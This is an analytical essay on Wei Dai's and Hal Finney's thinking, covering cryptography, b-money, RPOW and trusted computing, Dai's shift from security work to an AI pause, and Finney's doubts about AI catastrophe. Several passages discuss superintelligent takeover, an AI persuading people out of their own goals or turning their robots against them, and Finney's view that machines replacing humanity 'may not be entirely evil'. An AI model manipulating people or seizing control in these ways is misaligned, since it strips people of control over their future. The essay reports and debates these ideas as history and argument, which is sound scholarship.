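In a July 2012 LessWrong post called *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai said he had started writing Crypto++, a free library of encryption code for other programmers to use in their software, shortly after reading Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He wanted to make people more secure against something like the novel's villain, the Blight, a superintelligence that takes over whole civilisations. Studying cryptography then led him to the cypherpunks, who were concerned with privacy and freedom from government intrusion.

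On this account, Dai's fear of AI led him to the cypherpunks, so their politics can't have caused it. He may have simplified his motives in retrospect, and by 2012 he was writing for a forum full of people who worried about AI, but an older text supports him. Fourteen months before he announced b-money, Dai (1997), in *tunneling through the Singularity*, told the Extropians that the only thing to emerge from a Singularity might have the "personality" of the Blight, and he offered cryptography as evidence that the weak can sometimes hold out against the very strong.

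The title refers to another of Vinge's inventions, the bobble, a sphere inside which time stops. In the novel *Marooned in Realtime*, people in bobbles pass through the Singularity unchanged. Dai thought bobbles were physically impossible, but he wanted to know whether some other technology could do the same. An anarchist might want to escape a Singularity dominated by a single consciousness, or a pacifist a violent one. Others might not want the Singularity to interrupt a very long project, such as keeping a record of humanity. Dai also thought people might be less afraid of advanced technology if they knew they had a way out.

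The technology would have to protect people against opponents whose resources might be unimaginably greater. Cryptography was the only realistic technology Dai knew of that came close to doing this. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, the attacker's work grows exponentially with the user's work.

Dai acknowledged that the mathematical models behind these guarantees assume an attacker who can only read or change messages, so they don't cover physical attacks. He suggested that encrypted computation, which runs a program while its data stay scrambled, might hide a mind's thoughts from someone watching the hardware, though it would not stop anyone from destroying it. He had no answer to that, but he thought the problem deserved serious study because people needed to be able "to try again if the first Singularity turns out badly".

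In 1997, Dai was looking for a way for individuals who disliked the Singularity to opt out while everyone else carried on. He did not suggest stopping it, and he described the people who might want to escape as powerless to stop or alter it.

### Weapons, boycotts and other places where defence is expensive

Five months later, Dai tried to find cheap defences against physical attack. He asked the Extropians whether personal nuclear weapons or personal nuclear defences would be widely available first. He had already told the cypherpunks that individuals could not compete with governments in deadly force. His new question extended this argument, since an individual with a bomb endangers everyone nearby.

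Dai thought defence could catch up if people hid, as the hackers in *True Names* do, or used defences built from nanotechnology, meaning molecule-sized machines. Anders Sandberg (1998), in *Re: spears versus shields*, agreed that most weapons are much less useful against someone whose location is secret. But an attacker wouldn't need a location to use a disease designed to kill one particular person, and would need only a rough one for a large enough bomb. Sandberg also pointed out that a nuclear bomb hidden in a van kills people at a much greater distance than anyone could detect it from.

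Dai answered that a targeted disease would require the victim's genome, "so that should be carefully protected". He imagined a suit of cooperating nanomachines that would block heat and blast, repair radiation damage and carry its wearer out of the way. He also expected cities eventually to have a nuclear detector on every street corner. Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, doubted that any suit would save a person a few metres from the fireball. He was more worried about engineered viruses, because protective suits "tend to get pretty smelly with time" and hardly anyone could live permanently in sealed quarters.

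Dai's defences were much weaker here than in cryptography. A person can keep an encryption key secret but leaves DNA on every cup they drink from. Street-corner detectors require somebody to install them across a city, decide what they look for and send armed people when one goes off, so they are not a tool for individuals. Within a day, Dai had moved from the cypherpunk idea of hiding to something that sounds like a municipal surveillance system, though he did not remark on it.

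Dai returned to the problem of force in November 2001, a few weeks after the United States began bombing Afghanistan. In a post to the Extropians list, Samantha Atkins had called for a non-violent way to resolve the conflict. Dai (2001), in *non-violent conflict resolution*, replied that the only alternative he knew to the threat of violence was a boycott, in which everyone agrees to stop doing business with whoever is in the wrong and with anyone who still deals with them.

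Suppose an armed group gains 100 units by seizing a valley. If a boycott would make it lose 300 in trade, it has a good reason to leave. But a group that produces and trades little might lose only 30, and it will stay. Dai thought groups like this were common, and that people could also cheat on a boycott because it is hard to know who is trading with whom. In a postscript, he said non-violent methods might still work in cyberspace and linked to b-money, where people who break a contract can lose money they have already handed over.

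By 2001, Dai had already concluded that outside cyberspace a boycott gives the weak little protection against a strong enough opponent. He did not mention AI in this message, but a superintelligence that could make everything it needed would be an extreme case of the party he described, because a boycott would deprive it of nothing.

### Why Dai gave up on security work

Dai began posting on SL4 in 2002. Much of the discussion there concerned the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. SIAI hoped to build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence with goals that are good for humanity, before anyone else built an unfriendly one. In 2025 Dai wrote that he had argued against this race from the beginning. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a thread he started on 23 October 2004 called "SIAI's direction", so he was at least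 discussing the institute's strategy in public by then.

Dai preferred to make people smarter first, by improving human brains or uploading. In July 2011 he published *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, which includes a passage by Yudkowsky on this choice. Yudkowsky was not confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmenting humans, and said he might switch jobs if someone found a safer technique that was powerful enough. He objected only to people who took it for granted that enhancement was easier and safer. The two men disagreed less about how dangerous AI was than about whether to make people smarter before it arrived.

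In April 2012 Dai posted "against 'AI risk'" on LessWrong. Despite the title, he had not stopped worrying about AI. Three months later, in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, he again discussed a machine that takes over the world.

He opened that post with a quotation from Nick Szabo, who thought questions about an AI's goals were hopelessly vague and that only computer security was worth studying. Szabo argued that if all software were as secure as a good cipher, it would not matter how clever an attacking program was or what its goals were. Dai noted that he and Szabo had studied computer science at the same university and had developed similar ideas about digital money. He too had once thought security work was the best way to influence the Singularity, but he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

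Cryptography had given Dai hope, but in every other kind of security, physical or digital, he saw little progress and a large advantage for the attacker. Szabo had linked to a 2004 technical report on protecting Windows XP from viruses. Dai thought it strange to cite this eight years later, when malware could still easily infect the newest systems. Even security software such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL had contained flaws that let attackers in. If people couldn't keep each other out of their computers, he saw no reason to think they could protect their property from something smarter.

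Dai's other reason concerned the meaning of "secure". He imagined living in an impregnable fortress while an unfriendly AI sends in an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument, which persuades him to replace his own goals with the AI's. It is unclear whether he has kept his property rights, even though nobody has broken in or stolen a key. The AI might also persuade one of his robot servants to work for it while the robot believes it is still working for him. To decide whether Dai or the robot has been "subverted", we have to specify what their goals were and which ways of changing goals are legitimate. This is much the same problem as building a Friendly AI, so Dai thought security research could not avoid it.

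Dai's point about the offence–defence balance depends on how hard it is to attack and defend software, which can change. In a discussion the following month, he said he doubted that provably unhackable software was feasible. If programmers, or AI systems working for them, learn to prove with little effort that ordinary software has no security holes, his argument becomes weaker. The argument about the fortress would still hold, since a perfectly secure computer will still show its user a bad argument. But it is a better argument for studying persuasion than for giving up on security, because most attackers don't try to change people's beliefs when they can steal a password.

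Dai also described Friendly AI as the offensive approach to security, because it would make the world safe by taking it over. He granted that a machine that controlled the world could stop physical attacks and repair its own bugs, but it might still have mistaken values, which he found hard to tell apart from a security hole. He had therefore advised people not to attempt a Friendly AI until its builders had safely become more intelligent than any current human by some other means.

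In August 2012 Dai connected this change of mind to his cypherpunk years. He had noticed that SIAI's critics all recommended different things, and in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* he offered an unflattering explanation of his own recommendation. He tended to be too optimistic about a technology at first and to grow more pessimistic as he learned the details, so he was most hopeful about whatever he knew least about. His other example was the cypherpunk ideas, which he had been enamoured with but gave up on "after inventing some key pieces of the necessary technology" and seeing how it would have to work.

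This is Dai's most direct explanation of why he abandoned crypto-anarchy. His reason is technical, and he doesn't say here that he has come to like governments. His self-diagnosis also counts against the alternative he preferred in 2012, because he had studied brain enhancement and uploading much less than cryptography. It could also count against a pause, since Dai has built encryption software but has never had to run an international agreement.

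The post lists seven alternatives that critics preferred to building a Friendly AI: computer security, better laws and institutions, uploading, enhancing human intelligence, AI that doesn't act on its own, mainstream academic research, and more mundane goals. Stopping AI development is not on the list. Dai's advice to wait for smarter builders is close to a pause, but it would affect only people who chose to follow it.

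### What Dai said about government in 2014

In 2014, when journalists were trying to find out who had invented Bitcoin, one from a Portuguese newspaper asked Dai whether it had an anarchist motive that could endanger investors. Dai replied publicly on LessWrong that crypto-anarchy was very different from plain anarchy. He said the crypto-anarchists, or at least he himself, had wanted to create new virtual communities in which nobody ruled by threatening violence, not to destroy government.

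Dai's 2014 description is a fair account of his own position in 1998, though not of Tim May's. It sounds milder than the first paragraph of b-money, which describes a community where government is "permanently forbidden and permanently unnecessary". But that phrase is about life inside the community, where people cannot attack each other because they don't know each other's names or addresses. It does not call for abolishing the government outside. Dai's remark to Adam Back that the monopoly of force was a net benefit supports this reading.

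Dai had not softened his position much. When the journalist asked whether he would have patented b-money had he known what was coming, he replied that the whole point had been to create money that governments couldn't control or shut down by force, so he could hardly have enforced a patent on it. But an undated essay on his website proposes that governments pay for information goods, such as software, according to their measured value, as an alternative to intellectual property. He seems to have objected mainly to rule by force over people who cannot leave, and much less to public spending.

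Dai also admitted that he had not expected Bitcoin to matter as much as it did and still could not fully explain its success. In his experience, promising ideas, especially in cryptography, often came to nothing. He thought Bitcoin had benefited from appearing during a financial crisis and from its nearly fixed money supply, which gave early users the prospect of a fortune. Its success did not bring him back to the view that private tools could protect people from the most powerful actors.

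### The argument for a pause of several decades

By April 2024 Dai had moved from advising people to wait to supporting an AI pause, partly for political reasons. In a LessWrong comment, he wrote that he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, depending on the definition, and that his parents definitely had and had told him many stories about it. He thought that AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people at nearly everything, would increase the risk of totalitarianism, and he wanted a pause partly to gain time to work out how to avoid that.

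In 2025 Dai argued more broadly that AI would pose dangers even if engineers prevented machines from seizing control, which is the focus of most discussion of AI risk. He thought at least one of these dangers would probably require a long pause, perhaps of several decades, to reduce to an acceptable level. One was AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems can suffer and what people would owe them if so. Answering it may require an understanding of consciousness. Another was the concentration of power, which the economics of a world with AGI might favour so strongly that no good remedy exists. He also worried about AI that can persuade people of almost anything. Defending against this may require metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it has gone right.

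His argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will force people to answer certain philosophical questions, and these are very hard.
2. Finding good answers will take several decades or more.
3. Without a pause, advanced AI will arrive before the answers do.
4. Some mistakes made at that point will be permanent.
5. So a good outcome probably requires a pause long enough to find the answers.

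One reader told Dai that an idea he had posted to another mailing list in January 1999 already gave him most of a theory of consciousness. In that theory, an experience counts for more if a shorter computer program can pick it out from a description of the physical world. Dai disagreed, and asked how anyone would write down all possible experiences in a form that a program could use, or find out which of them are good and which bad. How much an experience counts also depends on the programming language, and he thought people could dismiss this difficulty in other uses of the mathematics but not here.

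Two other objections were more general. One researcher argued that academic philosophers had lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science now made the old problems tractable. Another reader thought that questions about values have no correct answers, so nobody would find any during a pause. Even if this is true of ethics, most of Dai's worry remains. Whether a machine is in pain does not seem to be a matter of taste, and an AI can talk people into things they would later regret whether or not moral facts exist.

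Dai's estimate of the time required is weaker. He bases it on fields such as the philosophy of mathematics and metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. Philosophers have worked on both for a very long time without agreeing. This is good evidence against an answer in the next five years, but it doesn't show that one would take several decades rather than much longer. One reader made this point by citing the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests, which people have been trying to solve for centuries. A thirty-year pause has a 27% chance of success if the chance of solving a problem is 10% in each decade, but only about 6% if it is 2%, and hardly anyone would halt a technology for a 6% chance.

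The estimate makes more sense together with Dai's older idea of improving human intelligence. When another writer described Dai's first choice as a pause combined with human enhancement, Dai answered the rest of the question without objecting to the description. A pause would then give today's philosophers another thirty years and also let people who are better at philosophy grow up, or be made, before anyone builds a superintelligence. But this adds a second speculative technology to the plan and raises questions about who gets enhanced and who decides.

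Few people who work on AI now expect machines that match human experts to take several decades, so a critic would do better to accept that AI will come first and ask whether it could do the philosophy itself. Dai has warned for several years that AI might be unusually bad at philosophy. Developers train AI with huge amounts of data or with quick, cheap feedback. A computer can run a program or check a proof within seconds, but nobody has a comparable test for a theory of consciousness or a plan for the next fifty years. Developers could reward answers that people find plausible, but Dai thinks this would mostly produce answers that sound right, because people who start out confused find many incompatible philosophies convincing, as the split between analytic and continental philosophy suggests.

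Dai has also noticed that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because scientists have to wait for experiments, while philosophers and strategists mostly don't. He wrote that he was not sure what followed from this. It is a serious problem for his argument if AI systems turn out to reason well about philosophy, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether they do.

The claim about permanent mistakes goes back to the 1997 post, in which Dai wanted people to be able to try again. People can still do that after some mistakes. For example, governments can repeal a bad law on AI welfare, just as the United States relaxed its encryption rules. A mistake becomes permanent when it removes the people who would correct it, or their wish to do so. Dai's fortress illustrates the loss of that wish, because a man whom an AI has argued out of his values no longer wants them back. A ruler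 whose AI systems do the work of soldiers and police could also stay in power indefinitely, because nobody else would be able to remove him. The claim therefore applies better to persuasion and concentrated power than to AI welfare, where people could keep arguing after making the wrong choice, although the suffering in the meantime could not be undone.

Dai thought that people who worked on AI safety early on shared the blame for how little time was left. In his view, they had underplayed the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause, and some who later supported a pause had never publicly admitted the mistake. He feared that a new movement to solve the remaining problems would repeat it, because people who build their careers and status on having a solution are slow to conclude that they need to stop. The criticism applies to Dai himself to some extent,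 since his 2012 list of alternatives left out a pause. Yudkowsky's circle had treated decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, as the central philosophical problem, and Dai conceded that he might have opposed this too weakly because it made his own work on the subject look more important.

### Whether anyone could hold such a pause

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is useful only if a long pause is possible and does less harm than it prevents. One reader told Dai that a long pause was not possible. He had believed since the early 1990s that no usefully long pause would happen, and he expected at most a brief "speed bump", even if most people came to want a pause. He thought people would probably build the machines without having solved anything and might avoid extinction by luck.

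Dai gave a partial answer around the turn of 2026, in a discussion about when to pause AI development. Someone had argued that a pause would do perhaps ten times as much good if it came later, when AI was capable enough to help with the research. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would create the inspection systems and the precedent for another, and that developers could use it to build AI that was better at philosophy and strategy, which would make a later pause more productive. He also thought it would preserve chances to influence the future that exist only early in the AI transition. He wanted the first pause to end only when people could build AI that was both aligned and competent in philosophy and strategy.

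Dai was surprised that William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, preferred to pause later. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5–10% of what it could be, a view about as pessimistic as Dai's. The two differ mainly over whether pausing once would use up a society's willingness to pause again. MacAskill's later pause is better if societies can manage only one short pause, while Dai's earlier one is better if a first pause makes a second easier. The history of arms control offers examples of both, and Dai's case would be stronger if he had discussed them.

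Another critic thought that metaphilosophy deserved some attention but that Dai set the bar too high. A complete solution may never be found, and if Dai requires one before AI development can resume, its absence becomes a reason for a policy with major downsides. Dai does have a condition for ending the pause, but it requires someone to judge whether an AI is competent at philosophy. If people could do this reliably, they would already have made much of the progress the pause is meant to allow.

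When somebody asked what he would do without a pause, Dai said that people were terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, so AI that gave good strategic advice would help. If he had a billion dollars to spend on AI labour, he would start by asking the AI what he should ask it. He recognised that leaders might not think to ask such questions and might not believe the answers. The same system could also tell different people different things, and he wondered what Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, was telling Musk about philosophy.

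The cypherpunk objection is that the inspectors and police a pause requires would have to stay in place for decades, and the officials in charge might exempt their own government. This is awkward for Dai, who wants a pause partly to prevent totalitarianism. He has argued that AI itself favours concentrated power, which implies that the risk of doing nothing may be greater, but in these exchanges he does not describe who would run the pause or how anyone would remove them.

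He has no great faith in the likely candidates. In 2024, when LessWrong users were discussing a government agency for AI safety, Dai asked how such an agency might go wrong and gave an example from his own work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, had a standard for "crypto modules". Programmers normally received his Crypto++ library as source code, which they could read and compile themselves. As a side effect of the standard, Dai could get the library certified only if he distributed it in executable form, already compiled into machine instructions.

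Hardly anyone can read a program in that form, so people who used the certified version had to trust that Dai had not hidden a backdoor, a secret way around the encryption. The rule was meant to show that software was trustworthy, but it kept users from checking the source code, which was the best way to find out. Dai and his colleagues asked for an exception, and the agency refused. Unlike the officials behind Clipper, nobody involved wanted to weaken encryption.

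An AI regulator could easily do something similar. For example, if it certifies a finished model and treats any later change as a new product, a developer who finds a flaw may leave it unfixed to keep the certificate. A pause is less prone to this kind of mistake than detailed safety standards, because a rule against training runs above a certain size requires fewer judgements about what is safe. Someone still has to choose the size and revise it as programmers learn to do more with less computing.

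Dai drew an even gloomier lesson from the competition among parents over their children's education, which has made raising children so expensive that some people have none. Governments had failed to deal with it even though it developed slowly and visibly. Dai concluded that "We are bad at governance" and that optimists about governing the largest risks should be somewhat less optimistic. This counts against his own proposal as much as anyone's. He could reply, with some justification, that governments too clumsy to manage a fast change should slow it down, but the same governments would have to agree on the pause and maintain it.

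### Aims and means

Dai's basic aim since the 1990s seems to have been to keep weaker people safe from much stronger parties, whether a state, an armed group or the Blight. In 1997 he hoped cryptography might show how to do this. By 2012 he had concluded that attackers had the advantage almost everywhere except in cryptography. Someone who held that view and still had the same aim would have good reason to stop relying on private tools and try to prevent the strongest attacker from existing.

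However, Dai has changed his mind about which means are acceptable, and new facts about technology don't fully explain the change. Someone who hides from the Singularity leaves other people free to go ahead, but a pause binds everyone, including researchers who think Dai is wrong, and if it is a law, the police enforce it. He once said he wanted communities free of the threat of violence, and he now supports a policy that would depend on such threats. His 2001 message about Afghanistan suggests why he might accept this. If boycotts fail against those who gain enough from doing wrong, they would also fail against a company or country that expected to gain a superintelligence.

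It is harder to say when Dai accepted it. He remarked favourably on the monopoly of force in December 1998, and he supported a pause by 2024. In between, he mostly wrote about what researchers should work on, which doesn't require a position on how the state should use force.

In 2026 Dai discussed his career and current concerns with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their subjects included whether AI systems would become wise as quickly as they became capable, how the pursuit of status distorts debates about AI, and "illegible problems", Dai's term for crucial issues that hardly anyone has noticed. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to converge on the same philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. To protect Dai's privacy, Forethought published an AI reading of an edited transcript instead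 of a recording of his voice.

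## Hal Finney: privacy software, verifiable hardware and early writing on AI

Dai had given up on security work by 2012, but Hal Finney was still writing security software in 2013, when he was almost completely paralysed and had to type with his eyes. Finney was on the same two mailing lists as Dai and shared his interest in digital money, but he is known more for what he built than for what he wrote. He also took a much calmer view of AI than Dai did, at least until 2002.

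### PGP, remailers and digital cash

Finney studied engineering at Caltech and programmed video games before he took up cryptography. According to his obituary in The New York Times, he began volunteering on PGP in 1991. A year later he wrote that cryptography appealed to him because he worried about corporations and governments snooping on people, and that the cypherpunks were working on "making Big Brother obsolete". His worry about corporations set him somewhat apart from May, who opposed laws that would stop companies from compiling files on people.

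A PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which decrypts it. The difficulty is knowing whose key is whose. If Eve passes off her key as Bob's, Alice will use Eve's key to encrypt her letters to Bob. Finney pioneered PGP's "web of trust", in which people sign the keys of others they know, so Alice can accept Bob's key if someone she trusts has signed it. In a press profile that Hanson quoted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2014, Finney said that he and Zimmermann wrote most of the changes for PGP 2.0 and that he had worked on it almost full-time. He received little credit because he kept quiet while prosecutors were investigating Zimmermann under the export rules. When the case ended, Zimmermann set out to make him the first employee of the new PGP company, and Finney stayed in the business until he retired in 2011.

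PGP hides the text of a message but not the sender. Nakamoto Institute's *Hal Finney* credits Finney with the first anonymous remailer, though May's 1992 announcement credited Finney and Eric Hughes together. The profile more narrowly claims that Finney was the first to combine remailers with PGP. This was important because the operator of a simple remailer can see both addresses and the text, so anyone who bribes, hacks or subpoenas that operator learns who wrote to whom.

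With encryption, Alice can use several remailers so that no single operator knows both the sender and the recipient. For example, to write to Bob through remailers in Boston, Amsterdam and Helsinki, she first encrypts her message and Bob's address with Helsinki's public key. She adds Helsinki's address and encrypts everything with Amsterdam's key, then adds Amsterdam's address and encrypts it all again with Boston's. The Boston operator removes one layer and finds only an instruction to forward the rest to Amsterdam. The Amsterdam operator learns that something came from Boston and should go to Helsinki. The Helsinki operator finds Bob's address but nothing about Alice.

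Someone who can watch all the lines can trace messages without the operators' help. If one message enters the Boston machine at 3 a.m. and one leaves a second later, they are almost certainly the same message. To prevent this, some remailers collect several messages, make them the same length and send them out in random order, but this works badly when few people use the remailer.

Finney also wrote about digital cash. His 1993 essays include "Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash" and "Detecting Double Spending", whose titles name the two main difficulties. A digital coin is a number that a bank has signed. If the bank recognises the number when a shop deposits it, the bank can list everything the customer buys. But people can copy the number, so the bank has to notice when it receives the same coin twice.

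The cryptographer David Chaum had solved the privacy problem with blind signatures. In the RSA system, a bank signs a number m by raising it to a secret power d, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to a public power e. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed large number, like hours on a clock. The customer chooses m and a random number r, and sends the bank m × rᵉ. The bank signs this and returns mᵈ × r. The customer divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a number the bank has never seen. When the signed number comes back as a coin, the bank can tell that it is genuine and unspent, but not whose it was.

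### How RPOW worked

In August 2004 Finney released a system called reusable proofs of work, or RPOW. It built on Back's hashcash, where the proof of work, or token, is a string of text whose hash begins with a certain number of zero bits. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer can calculate from any file. Each bit has an even chance of being zero, so a 20-bit token takes about a million tries and a 30-bit token about a billion. Finney wrote in *RPOW Theory* that his laptop needed about a day for a 36-bit token.

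People can use a hashcash token only once, since otherwise they could send the same token to a million recipients. Finney's server let them pass on a token's value by exchanging it for a new one. Alice sends the server a 30-bit token. The server counts the zeros, checks that the token isn't on its list of used ones, adds it to the list and signs a new 30-bit token for her. If she gives the new token to Bob, he immediately exchanges it for another, which makes any copy she kept worthless. Each extra bit doubles the work, so Bob can swap a 30-bit token for two 29-bit ones.

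The problem was that users had to trust Finney. Signing a 40-bit token took the server no longer than signing a 20-bit one, although it represented about a million times as much work. Anyone who controlled the signing key could therefore create tokens without doing the work. In *RPOW*, his introduction to the system, Finney wrote that he wanted to make this impossible even for himself as owner and operator.

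His solution was remote attestation, a cryptographic proof from a piece of hardware of which program it is running. He ran the server on an IBM 4758, a secure coprocessor, which is a small computer on a plug-in card built to protect its keys even from its owner. A user could check it as follows:

1. The card generates its own device key, and the private half never leaves the card. IBM vouches for this key with a root key that it prints in its manuals.
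2. Finney loads the RPOW program, which generates its signing keys inside the card.
3. The card signs a statement containing the program's hash and the program's public keys.
4. The user downloads Finney's source code, builds the program from it and calculates the hash. If the two hashes match, the card is running that program.
5. The user reads the source code, or relies on someone who has, to make sure it has no back door.

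Taral (2004), in *RPOW*, asked what stopped Finney from faking the statement. Finney (2004), in *RPOW*, pointed to IBM's published root key, which lets anyone confirm that a statement comes from a real IBM 4758 card. The public keys in the statement also matter, because without them he could have shown people the statement from an honest card while another machine signed the tokens.

Attestation also partly replaced Chaum's blind signatures as a way to protect privacy. Back explained that RPOW left out blind signatures for patent reasons, so a dishonest server could have tracked each token from one exchange to the next. In *Reusable Proofs of Work*, Finney answered this worry by inviting users to inspect the program and see that it kept no such record. He called RPOW the first of a planned series of "Transparent Servers".

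Users still had to trust IBM. Back noted that the company could vouch for a key it had made outside any card, and Wheeler and Wheeler (2004), in *RPOW*, mentioned reports of exploits against the 4758. A post on the blog ImperialViolet (2004) described IBM as fairly trustworthy, because it sold these cards to banks and had a strong financial reason to be honest. With such a card, customers could rely on a notary service run by a complete stranger. The same post expressed doubt that RPOW itself was very useful.

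Attestation also could not keep the server running. Although Finney couldn't forge tokens, he could stop the server by unplugging the card, and once he ended the project nobody could exchange tokens. Bitcoin avoids this because its users all keep copies of the ledger, as in the simpler version of b-money. When Nakamoto proposed it in 2008, Finney called it "a very promising and original idea". He ran the software almost as soon as it came out and, according to his wallet's records, received ten bitcoins from Nakamoto on 11 January 2009, in the network's first transaction. Some people suspected that he was Nakamoto, which he always denied.

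### The dispute over trusted computing

By the time Finney released RPOW, cypherpunks had been arguing about remote attestation for two years. EFF (2003) used the term "trusted computing" for a group of projects to make PCs more secure by changing their hardware. The best known were Microsoft's Palladium and a specification from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group. With either, an ordinary PC could prove to a distant company which software it was running.

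In *dangers of TCPA/palladium*, Back (2002) discussed the subject on both the cypherpunks and Cryptography lists that August. He thought people were arguing past each other partly because few had the energy to read a specification of some 300 pages. Peter Biddle, who worked on Palladium at Microsoft, replied that there were many misconceptions about both projects. In *TCPA/Palladium user interest vs third party interest*, Back (2002) then narrowed his complaint to remote attestation. He thought removing remote attestation would eliminate the worst problems, because owners would control the remaining features and nobody could discriminate against people who didn't use them.

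An example of his worry is a film company that refuses to send a film to any PC without an approved player, or a bank that refuses every browser but one. The owner could still install other software, but fewer and fewer services would work with it. Trisquel's *Trecherous Computing* reproduces an FAQ in which the security researcher Ross Anderson warned that the technology would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. According to a more precise message that William Arbaugh quoted in December 2003, attestation doesn't directly let outsiders control a computer, but it lets them exert control in a way they otherwise couldn't.

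Finney disagreed with the critics, though few signed posts show how he argued in 2002. ImperialViolet quotes a remark from that year in which the blogger says that "Hal and I" had pointed out interesting uses of TCPA. *August 2002 Archives by date* (2002), an index of the Cryptography list, lists 332 messages, none under Finney's name. More than 30 are from a defender of the technology who signed as AARG!Anonymous and posted through a remailer. One of these complained that many cypherpunks were promoting a false picture of TCPA. Finney held similar opinions, but that is not evidence that he wrote these posts.

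By April 2003 he was defending trusted computing on the Extropians list under his own name. Fabulich (2003), in *Uploads and Palladium*, quotes him as saying he couldn't explain why he read the public documents so differently from everyone else. The discussion was about uploads. An uploaded mind about to move to someone else's computer would want proof that the owner won't alter or mistreat it, and attestation could supply some of that proof. Witham (1993), in *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, had already asked both lists how an AI could know that it had privacy, even if truly tamper-proof computers existed.

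Dan Fabulich agreed that the technology had good uses, but he thought the example was misleading because the upload, like Microsoft, wants to dictate what other people do with data on their own machines. Attestation may only let people prove that they have accepted such terms, but they lose the choice if a government makes everyone run an approved operating system. Fabulich wrote that a government could already pass such a law but couldn't stop people from writing their own systems. Attestation could make the law enforceable. He also feared that a popular system might require users to give up control of their machines in return for attractive features, and that most would agree without noticing what they had lost.

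Fabulich had found a serious problem with the older cypherpunk argument. May thought a ban on encryption would fail because the police could not control everybody's computer, but compulsory attestation might let them do so. RPOW doesn't answer this objection, because its server proved its behaviour to the users, who had to prove nothing in return. Recent proposals to monitor AI chips also rely on attestation, and they too depend on who has to prove what to whom.

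### How soon Finney expected advanced AI

In November 1996 Yudkowsky suggested that the Extropians write an introduction to the Singularity under the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". His outline went from ever-faster computers to machines that increase their own intelligence, and then to the replacement of human society. Finney found this plausible as a "big picture", but he doubted the timetable, because researchers had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s and had made almost no progress. Uploading would require advances in many fields. Nanotechnology required an assembler, a machine that puts things together atom by atom, and it was very hard to build one without already having one.

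Finney also thought the feedback loop had already begun, since engineers were using fast computers to design faster ones, and that this helped explain why computing power grew exponentially. He said a Singularity might feel less dramatic to those taking part. If everyone thought ten times as fast, ten years of progress might fit into one calendar year, but they would still experience it as ten years.

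Finney once raised the issue of AI welfare, which Dai later gave as a reason for a pause. He wrote that research on AI and uploading might put conscious beings through painful or horrifying experiences, and that ethical objections could slow that research. He found the worry "almost laughable" because AI was so primitive, but said it could become relevant if researchers ever made real progress.

Finney was still unimpressed in June 2002, when he told Yudkowsky and Eugene Leitl that both were assuming rapid progress without much evidence. He cited the failure of Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing down huge numbers of facts. He added that, as far as he knew, no mainstream researchers had endorsed Yudkowsky's plan. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might present severe problems long before AI did.

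Finney was right to distrust precise dates, and history did not end in 2025, the year Yudkowsky had given. But Cyc was a poor guide to the future of AI, because later progress came mostly from systems that learn from data rather than relying on facts that people type in. Finney also seems to have been wrong to expect nanotechnology before AI, since AI has advanced enormously while nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

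### Why he doubted that AI would destroy humanity

Finney set out his doubts about AI catastrophe most fully on 2 October 2000. The day before, Leitl had written, with some dark humour, that standard procedure was to "nuke preemptively" anyone whose work was dangerous enough. Finney replied that an attempt to evolve a self-improving AI would lead to disaster only if the method produced an AI, the AI improved itself without hitting a bottleneck, it wanted to wipe out humans, and it succeeded. He added that one also had to assume that outcome would be bad.

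He did not give probabilities. If each of the four factual steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, which would still be alarming for human extinction. At 80% each, it is 41%. Listing the steps therefore can't show that the danger is small. That depends on the reasons for doubting each step.

Finney thought a bottleneck was plausible because smarter brains would be more complex, and this complexity might grow faster than the intelligence available to understand it. J. R. Molloy, who quoted the argument at length, answered that a smarter brain would also be better at improving itself. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each redesign makes an AI 10% better at design but makes the next redesign 20% harder. Progress then slows, with each round taking about 9% longer than the last. If each redesign instead makes the AI 20% better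 and the next redesign 10% harder, each round takes about 8% less time. If the first round took a year, any number of further rounds could then fit within 12 years, until the AI reached some physical limit. Neither man had measurements of these effects.

He also doubted that an AI would necessarily want to kill people, since it might find them useful. He mentioned Greg Bear's novel *Moving Mars*, in which hidden superintelligences run a seemingly free society. People in such a world might all survive but would have permanently lost control of their future, so this is not much of an argument against AI risk as people now define it. His doubts about the AI's power were more relevant. He wrote that "Super-intelligence is not omnipotence" and that greater intelligence had not always won in history or evolution.

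Finney thought it "may not be entirely evil" for machines to replace humanity if they were more conscious, perceptive and curious than people. He distinguished this from mindless nanomachines eating the planet, and said he was not recommending that humanity be replaced. Samantha Atkins objected that nobody can step outside humanity to make such a judgement, while Hanson thought Finney had described a reasonable way to do it. Finney returned to the idea in November, suggesting that our "mind children" might carry on the human legacy without biological humans. His distinction depends heavily on whether the machines would be conscious, because an intelligent successor that experienced nothing would be much closer to the mindless nanomachines.

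### Restrictions on AI research

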